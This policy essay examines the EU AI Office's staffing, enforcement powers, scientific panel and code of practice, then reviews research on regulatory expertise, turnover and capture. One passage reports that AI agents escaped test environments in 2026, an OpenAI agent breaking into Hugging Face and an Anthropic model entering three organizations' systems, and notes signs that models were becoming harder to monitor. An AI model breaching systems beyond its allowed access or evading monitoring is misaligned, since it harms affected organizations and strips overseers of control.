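The office has six units and two senior advisers, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. One unit covers safety and another covers regulation and compliance. The other four deal mainly with research, innovation and the use of AI in areas such as health. Much of the office therefore exists to promote AI.

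In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission had originally expected to need only about 100 people, 80 recruited and 20 transferred from elsewhere in the Commission, and had no additional money for them (Euronews, 2024). In early 2025, critics writing in the European Business Review counted about 85 staff, only around 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone.

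Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office's recent job advertisements offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000. The top figure was about three-fifths of what the British institute was offering its best-paid researchers, though EU staff pay very little tax. The office could also hire only EU citizens, whereas the British institute could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other work while they waited. At least two employees moved to the British institute in 2025.

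The office hired its first technology specialists as contract agents, whom EU staff rules generally limit to six years at the Commission. That is long enough to learn the law and build relations with developers, but the office will have to replace many of these specialists when they are most experienced.

### The search for a scientific adviser

When the office opened in mid-2024, two senior posts, lead scientific adviser and head of AI safety, were vacant. The Commission expected to fill them that summer or later, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). The Commission didn't name a head of AI safety until December 2025, when it chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

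The search for an adviser to lead the office's scientific work on general-purpose models, especially testing, took even longer. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Commission had advertised the job in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but still hadn't chosen anyone in May 2025. The Commission preferred a European. Two years earlier it had picked an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief competition economist, and she had withdrawn after President Macron and others objected to her nationality. The preference was understandable after that, but it excluded many of the people who knew most about frontier models.

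Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, finally became the office's lead scientific adviser around the time enforcement began, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. He studies how to verify that partly random systems will do what their designers intend. This expertise is relevant, but he arrived after the office had spent two years preparing its methods.

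### Powers over developers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Developers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

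For the first year, the Commission couldn't enforce these rules. Its powers since August 2026 go well beyond those of CAISI or the British institute:

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers | First requests on August 24; further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the fall |
| Evaluation | Obtain access to a model and test it, or appoint outside experts to do so | None announced |
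| Required changes | Make a developer comply with the law or reduce a serious risk | None announced |
| Market restriction | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None, though a spokesman mentioned the possibility in September |
| Fine | Charge up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

A developer can also be fined for giving incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

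The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package known as the AI omnibus, after negotiators reached a political agreement in May. The package gave companies and public bodies more time to meet some of the rules on high-risk uses of AI, but it didn't postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### The first requests

The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after the powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Virkkunen said they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients.

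The office was also dealing with AI agents that had escaped their test environments that summer. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three organizations. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control, and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

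Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November it had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

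The law may not cover these incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can punish a company for what happened during a test. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The British institute has warned that risks now appear while a model is still in development, and a broad exemption would prevent the EU's testers from using their strongest powers at that stage.

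### The scientific panel

The AI Act also created a panel of outside scientists to advise the office and, if necessary, warn it. The Commission invited applications in 2025 and appointed 60 experts in June 2026. They needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and a record of influential research. At least 48 of the 60 had to come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any of those countries. Members serve renewable two-year terms.

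No member of the scientific panel may work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to declare jobs, advisory roles and research funding from the previous five years, and current investments. The Commission publishes the declarations, so outsiders know more about these advisers' interests than they did about David Sacks's or, at first, Matt Clifford's.

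The rules still permit some ties to the industry. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI before release. Another, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Excluding such people would reduce the risk of capture, but the panel would lose members who have seen how companies test their models. A sensible compromise is to keep them off cases that involve their clients or former employers, and the Commission has to consider conflicts of interest when it assigns work.

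The panel is more independent of the companies than of the Commission. The Commission appoints the panel's chair from among the members, on their recommendation, and can dismiss members who break the rules. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide the secretariat. In November the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page still listed Abate as a member, although he had joined the AI Office, which the panel is supposed to warn. The list may have been out of date.

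### What would follow an alert

The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk in the EU, or that the office should classify a model as posing systemic risk but hasn't. Members can prepare an alert without waiting for the office to ask. They have to identify a contact at the company and explain the facts and their reasons. A majority of the panel has to approve the alert, which means at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

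Suppose the panel concluded that a released model could help people attack power stations. It would send an alert to the AI Office through a secure system. The Commission would inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before using its powers to investigate. The Commission could then ask the developer for test results and, if these weren't enough, demand access to the model. It could appoint members of the panel to run the tests. If they found a serious risk, the Commission could require better safeguards or take the model off the market. The developer could avoid some of these measures by offering commitments that the Commission would make binding. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to reply. The developer could challenge the fine in the EU's top court.

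An alert could therefore lead to a process that could take months, or the Commission could decline to start one. Even so, a formal alert backed by 31 scientists would be much harder to overlook than the FAA analysts' estimate of future 737 MAX crashes.

The panel's main difficulty would be getting evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets a member in charge of a task request company data if a third of the panel supports the request, but the office can refuse. If it agrees, only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task may see the data. Most members voting on an alert would therefore have to trust a few colleagues' account of evidence they couldn't read. The regulation provides pay only for tasks the office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative would apparently be unpaid.

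The Commission had announced no qualified alert by early December 2026, but the panel has influenced the office in a more modest way. On October 9 it held a special meeting about the escaped agents and about signs that new models were becoming harder to monitor. It then contributed questions to the requests for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission had also asked the two companies about the monitoring problem. The Commission chose to hold the meeting, so it may already have intended to ask about this, but the panel at least helped decide what the companies had to answer.

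### Writing the code of practice

Outside experts had more influence on the rules themselves. The AI Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to fulfill them. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead its drafting. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on reducing risks. About 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part, and the chairs published several drafts for comment.

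The code was due on May 2, 2025, but the Commission didn't publish it until July 10, three weeks before the rules took effect. An official told Kroet that participants had asked for longer consultations. American technology companies complained that the drafts were restrictive and burdensome, while publishers objected to the treatment of copyright.

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, alleged that the largest companies had privileged access. Developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants attended large online meetings where they could submit questions and vote on which should be answered. The Commission defended the process as open because every participant could comment in writing on each draft. The AI Act lets the office invite developers to help draw up the code, while researchers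 and campaigners may "support the process".

The chairs needed to know whether companies could carry out a proposed test and what it would cost, and the companies were the best source. But a developer's claim that a requirement is impossible is harder to contradict when it is made in a private workshop than in public, so the workshops carried some risk of information capture.

The drafts moved somewhat in the companies' favor. By the third, in March 2025, assessing the risk of large-scale discrimination had gone from mandatory to optional for developers of the most advanced models. Several members of the European Parliament protested. The chairs may have been responding to industry, or may have decided that discrimination depends more on how people use a model than on the model itself.

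The final code kept other demands, including that developers of the most advanced models bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, and give the AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time of its release. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the law, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta would probably have signed a code that the industry had captured, though the companies that did sign may have won concessions that mattered more to them.

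Four of the 13 people who led the drafting of the code, including Bengio, now sit on the scientific panel. They can explain what the drafters meant, which helps with consistency. But they may be slow to recognize when a test they recommended in 2025 no longer works.

### Legal power and candor

Companies that are required to answer the AI Office's questions may give better answers, or they may have their lawyers write them. Company engineers have worked with CAISI and the British institute to fix weaknesses, but they might be less open with the AI Office because it could use what they say to justify a fine.

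Some signs suggest that the AI Act has improved what the EU knows. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the law, Euractiv reported. The company also disclosed the incident publicly, so the EU would have learned of it anyway, though perhaps in less detail. The later requests are better evidence, because the office decided that the companies' voluntary documents left out too much and was able to insist on more, whereas CAISI can only ask again when it finds a company's answers inadequate. But the companies' replies to the EU aren't public, so nobody outside can judge whether they were more complete.

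The evidence that companies have become more guarded is weaker. Mätzler described the office's approach before August as "very cooperative" and the new requests as more demanding than they looked, but Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU and has some interest in stressing how demanding regulators are. In the spring of 2026, before the office could require access, Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which doesn't enforce the AI Act. The company may have preferred an agency that couldn't fine it, or it may have wanted cybersecurity specialists to see a model known for hacking.

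Legal power also doesn't ensure early access. The British institute tested Mythos in April 2026 with no legal power to require access, while the AI Office could not even demand information until August. A developer can keep a model out of Europe, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos 5.1, and the EU has little power over a model that nobody there can use. In September, the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

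The office's greater weakness so far is that it depends on what companies write about themselves. In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as their test results and computing use. Boeing had legal duties to the FAA too, but the agency didn't understand MCAS well enough to notice what the company had left out. The AI Office's roughly 40 safety staff could reduce that risk by testing models themselves. They have had the power to do so since August, but the Commission hasn't announced that they have used it.

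## What studies of officials and agencies have measured

The EU's specialists now have a right to examine AI models, but they still have to learn enough to use it well, and nobody can order officials to become experts. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a mathematical model of when officials find that effort worthwhile. Wider research like this is a useful check on individual cases such as CAISI and the British institute, which differ in money, leadership and political surroundings as well as in their place in government. Studies of hundreds of programs or millions of employees can separate some of these influences, though most measure something slightly different from where experts are placed.

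### When learning is worth the effort

In Gailmard and Patty's model, a legislature employs an official for up to two periods. Some officials, the "zealots", care about policy, while the "slackers" care only about pay. Any official can pay a cost, *c*, to learn about conditions that affect how a policy will turn out. The legislature can't offer bonuses for learning, but it can give an expert more discretion, *D*, meaning a wider range of policies to choose from. Private employers pay more than the government, so slackers leave after the first period and never bother to learn. A zealot who has learned will want to stay if

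Φ₁(D₂) − Φ₀(D₁) > (w − r) + qc

Here Φ₁(D₂) is how satisfied the zealot expects to be with policy after staying on as an expert with the second period's discretion. Φ₀(D₁) is how satisfied the zealot would be if an uninformed newcomer with less discretion made policy. Private pay is *w*, government pay is *r*, and *q* is the share of zealots among new recruits. The term *qc* reflects a zealot's greater temptation to leave when the replacement will probably learn the job too.

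In Gailmard and Patty's model, either nobody learns the job and everyone leaves, or the zealots learn it and stay while the slackers leave. If officials and legislators disagree about policy at all, the legislature can't get experts who have no views of their own. Zealots in the model also put more effort into learning the job when it is more secure.

A simpler calculation shows why an expert needs both time and influence. Suppose she must spend effort worth 10 to master a system, and gains 4 for each year in which officials follow her advice. If the chance that they follow it in any year is *p*, her expected gain over five years is 5 × 4 × *p*, or 20*p*, which exceeds 10 if *p* is above 0.5. In two years she can gain at most 8, so the effort isn't worthwhile even if officials always follow her advice. If she also gives up 1 a year in pay by working for the government, *p* must be above 0.75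 for the effort to be worthwhile over five years.

On these made-up numbers, an adviser whom the president heeds nine times in ten but who leaves after 14 months, as David Sacks did, gains only about 4. An agency specialist who gets a hearing three times in ten but stays for ten years gains 12. An expert can have more influence in the White House but more time in an agency. A short stay matters less for technical skill, since someone who already understands AI has less to learn, than for knowledge of how the government works. Gailmard and Patty's argument applies only to expertise that is worth more inside the job than outside it.

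Some evidence suggests that being heard matters in practice. Bertelli and Lewis (2013), in *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, found that federal executives were more likely to plan to leave when their agency's senior executives had little influence over policy. Executives who had built up knowledge specific to their agency were less likely to plan to leave. The study measured intentions to leave, which are weaker evidence than resignations, but the pattern is what the model predicts.

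### Why leaders want their own advisers

In *The Politicized Presidency* (1985), the political scientist Terry Moe described how voters hold presidents responsible for almost everything the government does, though presidents control only part of it. Even competent agencies may be slow to do what a president wants. According to Wolf's account of the theory in *Neutral and Responsive Competence*, voters' expectations push presidents away from neutral experts and toward people who respond to their political needs. Presidents can't easily redesign departments, so they bring decisions into the White House and put loyal people in charge of agencies.

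Moe's theory predicts that presidents of either party will do this. It fits the plan to move CAISI's leaders, which the White House justified by complaining about coordination with Commerce. It also fits Andy Burnham's decision to bring the British institute into the Cabinet Office, though Moe was writing about presidents. But the theory is better at explaining why leaders centralize than at showing that centralizing works. *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* (Lewis, 2009) argued that presidents often create political posts to reward supporters, and that filling agencies with appointees can make the agencies harder to control.

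In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave another reason for keeping like-minded experts close. They considered an expert who knows something that a leader needs to know but can't check. Suppose an AI model's danger could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The president wants restrictions to match the danger, and the expert would like them 0.1 stricter. If the president believed exact figures, the expert would exaggerate, so the president discounts them. The most the expert can credibly communicate is whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If the expert wanted restrictions 0.25 stricter or more, the president could learn nothing from the expert. If they wanted the same restrictions, the expert would report the true figure.

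This is an argument for advisers who share the leader's aims, but it has limits that matter for AI. The model assumes experts can't prove what they say, whereas an AI tester can often show a colleague the jailbreak, and evidence that can be checked is useful even from someone the president distrusts. The argument also covers only candor toward the leader, and an expert who shares the president's aims may tell the president more and Congress less, particularly if the findings are embarrassing.

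Disagreement between an adviser and a leader can be useful. Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik showed in *Opinions as Incentives* (2009) that an adviser who disagrees with the leader about the likely answer has more reason to look for evidence, because only evidence will change the leader's mind. Such an adviser may also hide inconvenient results, but they found that the leader can still be better off, since a like-minded adviser may never do the research.

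### Appointees and career managers

The largest body of evidence compares presidential appointees with career civil servants. Under George W. Bush, the White House budget office scored federal programs from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) uses the scores of 614 programs, along with biographies of the officials who ran them.

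| Who ran the program | Average time in the post | Had worked in the bureau before | Had managed in business or a nonprofit | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career managers | 38 months | 71% | 4% | 69.6 |
| Appointees whom the Senate confirmed | 20 months | 25% | 46% | 63.5 |
| Other appointees in the senior executive ranks | 17 months | 37% | 52% | 58.7 |

Appointees tended to run bigger and more expensive programs, which may be harder to manage. After allowing for a program's type, budget and political origins, Lewis found that appointees' programs scored 5 to 6 points lower. This modest difference is enough to move a program from the 10th percentile to the 5th.

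Experience seems to explain much of it. Managers who had previously worked in the bureau scored about 4 to 6 points higher. Another ten months in the post was associated with about 2 more points, though the benefit disappeared after seven years or more. Neither business experience nor a graduate degree made a measurable difference. Former White House and congressional staff scored 13 to 15 points higher on whether a program had a clear purpose and a sensible design, but no higher on planning, management or results. Perhaps people who have worked near political leaders are good at turning the leaders' wishes into a program, but need someone else to run it.

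The scores are imperfect. Agencies and the budget office filled in the questionnaires together, so a manager who knew the bureau well may have been better at answering. But the budget office worked for the president who had chosen the appointees, so any favoritism would probably have made the gap look smaller. When Lewis replaced the numerical scores with the office's five broad grades, from "ineffective" to "effective", the gap was no longer statistically detectable once he included all the controls.

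Programs whose managers had fixed terms scored 11 or 12 points higher than others, a larger gap than the one between appointees and career managers. This mildly supports giving CAISI's director a fixed term. But only about 7 percent of the programs had such managers, and Congress may give fixed terms to managers at agencies that already have unusually strong reputations or clear tasks.

Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, extended the comparison to 1,016 programs and found lower scores for those run by appointees from the president's campaign or party than for those run by other appointees. A technically qualified appointee to an AI body might therefore do better than the overall average for appointees suggests. The scores don't cover central advisers, who have no programs to grade. The scores can therefore help Congress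 decide who should run a testing center, but not whether the center belongs in a department or the White House.

### Elections and turnover

Career officials stay longer than political appointees, nearly all of whom leave when a new president arrives. To find out whether career officials also leave when the president changes, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, studied the records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees.

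About 7.7 percent of the most senior career executives left in a normal year, compared with 9.3 percent in a president's first year, a difference of about 110 departures from a corps of roughly 7,000. The departure rate hardly changed for most employees, but it fell by 0.4 percentage points among senior staff just below the executives, possibly because they hoped to be promoted into the empty posts.

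Executives were more likely to leave agencies whose missions clashed with the new president's politics, such as liberal agencies under a Republican, especially in the first three years. Bolton and colleagues estimated that a high-priority agency that suited the president would lose 19.8 percent of its senior career executives over three years. A low-priority agency that didn't suit a president just taking office would lose 25.9 percent. An AI center is unlikely to be a low priority now, but its mission can still fall out of favor, as "safety" did in 2025.

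These numbers support protecting experts by making them career officials, but they cover a period when presidents mostly left such officials alone, and they end well before the mass dismissals of 2025. The records don't show why people left. They also exclude the military departments and many sensitive jobs, so an AI specialist who tests models on classified systems may not resemble the average employee in the study.

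Mark Richardson surveyed federal executives and found that those who considered their agency politicized were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that would build their expertise. Officials who disagreed with the appointees above them were more likely to perceive politicization, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect came from the appointees' conduct and how much from the disagreement. But Gailmard and Patty's model predicts the same response to either, because an official who expects to have less influence gains less from building expertise.

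Evidence from a much older reform supports the same conclusion. In *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity*, Moynihan reviews research on the US Post Office, which performed better after it adopted civil service rules because fewer workers left, especially in election years. He also warns that politicization discourages officials from passing on facts their superiors won't like. This may be worse than turnover for a body that tests AI because, unlike an empty post, an official's silence isn't visible to outsiders.

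### Empty posts and acting leaders

Piper and Lewis (2023), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, used a 2020 survey of federal executives to study vacancies in posts that require Senate confirmation. Executives in agencies where such a post had been vacant for three or four years rated their agency's performance about one standard deviation lower than executives in agencies with confirmed leaders. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that is roughly the difference between an average agency and one in the bottom sixth.

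Executives who lack a permanent boss may be unhappy and mark their agency down for that reason. A second study, *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025), asked executives to rate other agencies they worked with closely. Agencies with vacancies still received lower ratings after the researchers adjusted for differences between Republicans' and Democrats' opinions. This makes the result more convincing, but presidents may also be slow to fill posts in agencies they neglect in other ways, and that neglect could explain the lower ratings.

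Richardson and colleagues illustrate the likely mechanism with the government's personnel office, whose staff process retirement claims by hand. Automating the work would take years and need the cooperation of hundreds of other agencies. Kathleen McGettigan, a capable career official who led the office for the first half of 2021, had no prospect of finishing such a project. Her staff knew that the next director might abandon it, and outside groups had little reason to commit to a leader who would soon leave.

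CAISI's director doesn't need Senate confirmation, so the effect there may differ in size, but it probably works the same way. A company may hesitate to spend months preparing a secure test site for an acting director who might leave before it opens. Still, an acting leader may be better than a poor permanent one. O'Connell, a scholar of administrative law who has reviewed the evidence, concludes that acting leaders generally hurt performance but sometimes bring expertise an agency needs.

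### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence that a future job can influence an official's decisions comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Most of these were law firms that file applications for inventors.

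Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, or about 8 to 12 extra patents for every 100 applications. The comparison is unusually good because the patent office distributes applications almost at random among examiners in the same narrow specialty. The researchers could also compare an examiner's decisions about the future employer with the same examiner's other decisions, and allow for some law firms filing better applications than others.

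Several other results make it less likely that examiners granted a firm more patents, and then wanted to join it, because its work was good. Examiners also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more of the applications from other firms in the same postal district as the one that eventually hired them. They favored firms near the colleges they had attended, where they were more likely to look for work. The favoritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring. Other inventors cited the favored patents 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

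Tabakovic and Wollmann found no explicit deals and don't conclude that the government should ban such moves. A ban might put off talented applicants, and the hope of a better job might make examiners work harder. The patent office gives junior staff unusual freedom. Supervisors formally approve their decisions but are often too busy to examine them, and each letter to a law firm carries the examiner's name.

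### Stricter officials at financial regulators

Studies of financial regulators have mostly found less evidence of capture. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied more than 300 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally been tougher, apparently because winning difficult cases demonstrated their skill. Some groups showed signs of leniency, particularly lawyers in Washington. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that the overall result doesn't show how a lawyer treated a particular future employer, which their own study could measure.

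David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more bank regulators moved to industry in periods of strict enforcement. Banks seem to value people who understand complicated rules, so regulators don't have to be lenient to get hired. The same may happen in other industries. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, a one-standard-deviation increase in the regulation a firm faced led it to appoint 10.3 to 28.9 percent more former regulators. If governments regulate AI more heavily, companies will probably hire more of the officials who wrote and enforced the rules.

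The number of officials who move from agencies to private work is a weak measure of their conduct. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, cites a count of 789 notices over five years in which former SEC staff disclosed plans to represent outside companies before the agency. The count shows how common the practice was, but not whether the lawyers involved were tough or lenient, because both would have filed the same notice.

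The patent and SEC results can both be right, because the two jobs reward different behavior. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few people notice, and a law firm benefits directly when one is generous. An SEC lawyer handles a few prominent cases, and losing one doesn't impress anyone. AI testers are probably more like the SEC lawyers when they search for weaknesses, since a company that wants to hire testers will prefer those who found the most. But an official who decides how long a company has to fix a weakness, or how severely a report describes it, is more like the patent examiner. A testing center could reduce the risk by having someone else make those decisions, ideally someone with no plans to work for the company.

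Working close to power itself creates demand for former officials. Bolton and McCrain argue in *A foot out the door* that policy expertise and closeness to political decisions both influence which federal employees leave to become lobbyists. Central advisers and envoys work very close to those decisions, even when they lack policy expertise.

Another study of banks, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), bears more directly on where to put experts. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared federal and state examiners who inspected the same banks in turn on a set schedule. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners' future job prospects explained the difference. State examiners apparently worried more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources. Trained examiners can therefore reach different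 verdicts on the same bank because they work for different institutions. Some members of Congress have a similar worry about CAISI's place in the Commerce Department.

### Capture through information

An official with no interest in an industry job can still depend on industry for facts. In the best-known account of this, *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described agencies receiving too much information. American agencies generally have to consider every significant comment on a proposed rule, and a court may overturn the rule if they ignore one. The law puts almost no limit on how much anyone can submit. Companies can therefore send in so much technical material that the agency spends its time answering them, while groups with less money give up. This can happen even when companies act in good faith, because a careful lawyer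 will include every argument that might matter in court.

In a later study of 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution, Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters (2011) found that before the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a rule, industry had more than a hundred times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Public interest groups didn't comment on about half of the rules. These counts measure who took part and how much, not whether the final rules were worse. Industry may have been in contact more often because it ran the factories and had more to explain.

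In Wagner's version of information capture, the regulator receives too much information, whereas with the 737 MAX it lacked a few crucial facts. An AI regulator could face either problem. A company might leave out the one test that went badly, or it might send the EU's AI Office thousands of pages that 40 specialists have no time to read. A legal right to demand documents helps with omissions but can make the overload worse. In both cases, the regulator is better off if its own staff know which test result to ask for.

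### How to prove capture

People often allege regulatory capture when they dislike a decision. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter standard. The accuser should first explain what the public interest required, in terms that others could dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. Finally, they must show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

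Few of the accusations about AI advisers meet this standard. Sacks got the looser chip export limits he wanted, but reasonable people disagree about whether the old limits served the public interest better. Nobody has shown that a company asked for the halt to CAISI's reports, or that private workshops with developers led the EU's drafters to weaken the code of practice. Even the patent study falls slightly short, because it shows that examiners changed their behavior but not that law firms set out to change it.

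Carpenter and Moss's standard may be too demanding for information capture, which can happen without anyone intending it. They would not count such cases as capture, but the public would be no better protected. Their standard is most useful for deciding whom to blame. A government that only wants to prevent harm can act on less evidence, for example by hiring its own testers once it notices that it cannot check a company's claims.

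Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, in which industry influence makes regulation less useful but still better than none. The distinction matters because critics sometimes treat any sign of industry influence as a reason to abolish or bypass an agency. A testing center that softened some of its reports could still find weaknesses that companies would otherwise have missed, so Congress might do better to repair it.

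### Where the older evidence may not apply

AI specialists can earn far more outside government than most of the officials in these studies could. A patent examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a new patent attorney could earn as much as $160,000. The pay gap between a government AI researcher and one at a leading company is much larger. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modeled pay and promotion in public agencies and concluded that the right policies depend heavily on whether private employers value what officials learn. Secure jobs and interesting work can keep staff who have mastered an obscure benefits system, but may not be enough to keep someone who has spent two years learning to break the safeguards of frontier models.

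Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly, which weakens the case for long tenure. The expert who spent 10 to master a system could recover that in five years, but only if the system stayed much the same. If her knowledge lasted two years, she would gain at most 8 before having to start again. Long service still makes sense if keeping up takes much less effort than starting over. That is probably true of an engineer who tests new models every month, and less true of a manager who has stopped doing technical work. Knowing how to run a fair test, or which official can get a warning to a minister, stays useful for longer.

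The number of possible employers also matters. Hundreds of law firms hire patent examiners, so an examiner who annoys one can apply to many others. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a tester who publicly embarrasses one loses access to a noticeable share of the best-paid jobs, although a rival might want to hire them.

These questions will be hard to settle with statistics. Tabakovic and Wollmann had more than a million decisions to analyze, while CAISI had completed only dozens of evaluations by May 2026, most of them confidential. The work on AI bodies from 2025 and 2026, such as the studies of chief AI officers' other jobs and later careers, consists mainly of counts. These can show that an officer is overloaded or made an unusual career move, but not whether the officer would have made better decisions elsewhere in government.

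Testing centers could support better research without revealing dangerous details by recording who worked on each evaluation, how the report changed between drafts, and where the staff went next. An outside researcher with permission to see those records could check whether testers had been more lenient toward their future employers. The British institute would be a sensible place to start because it has the most staff and evaluations, but even there a researcher would need several years of records to tell a pattern from a coincidence.
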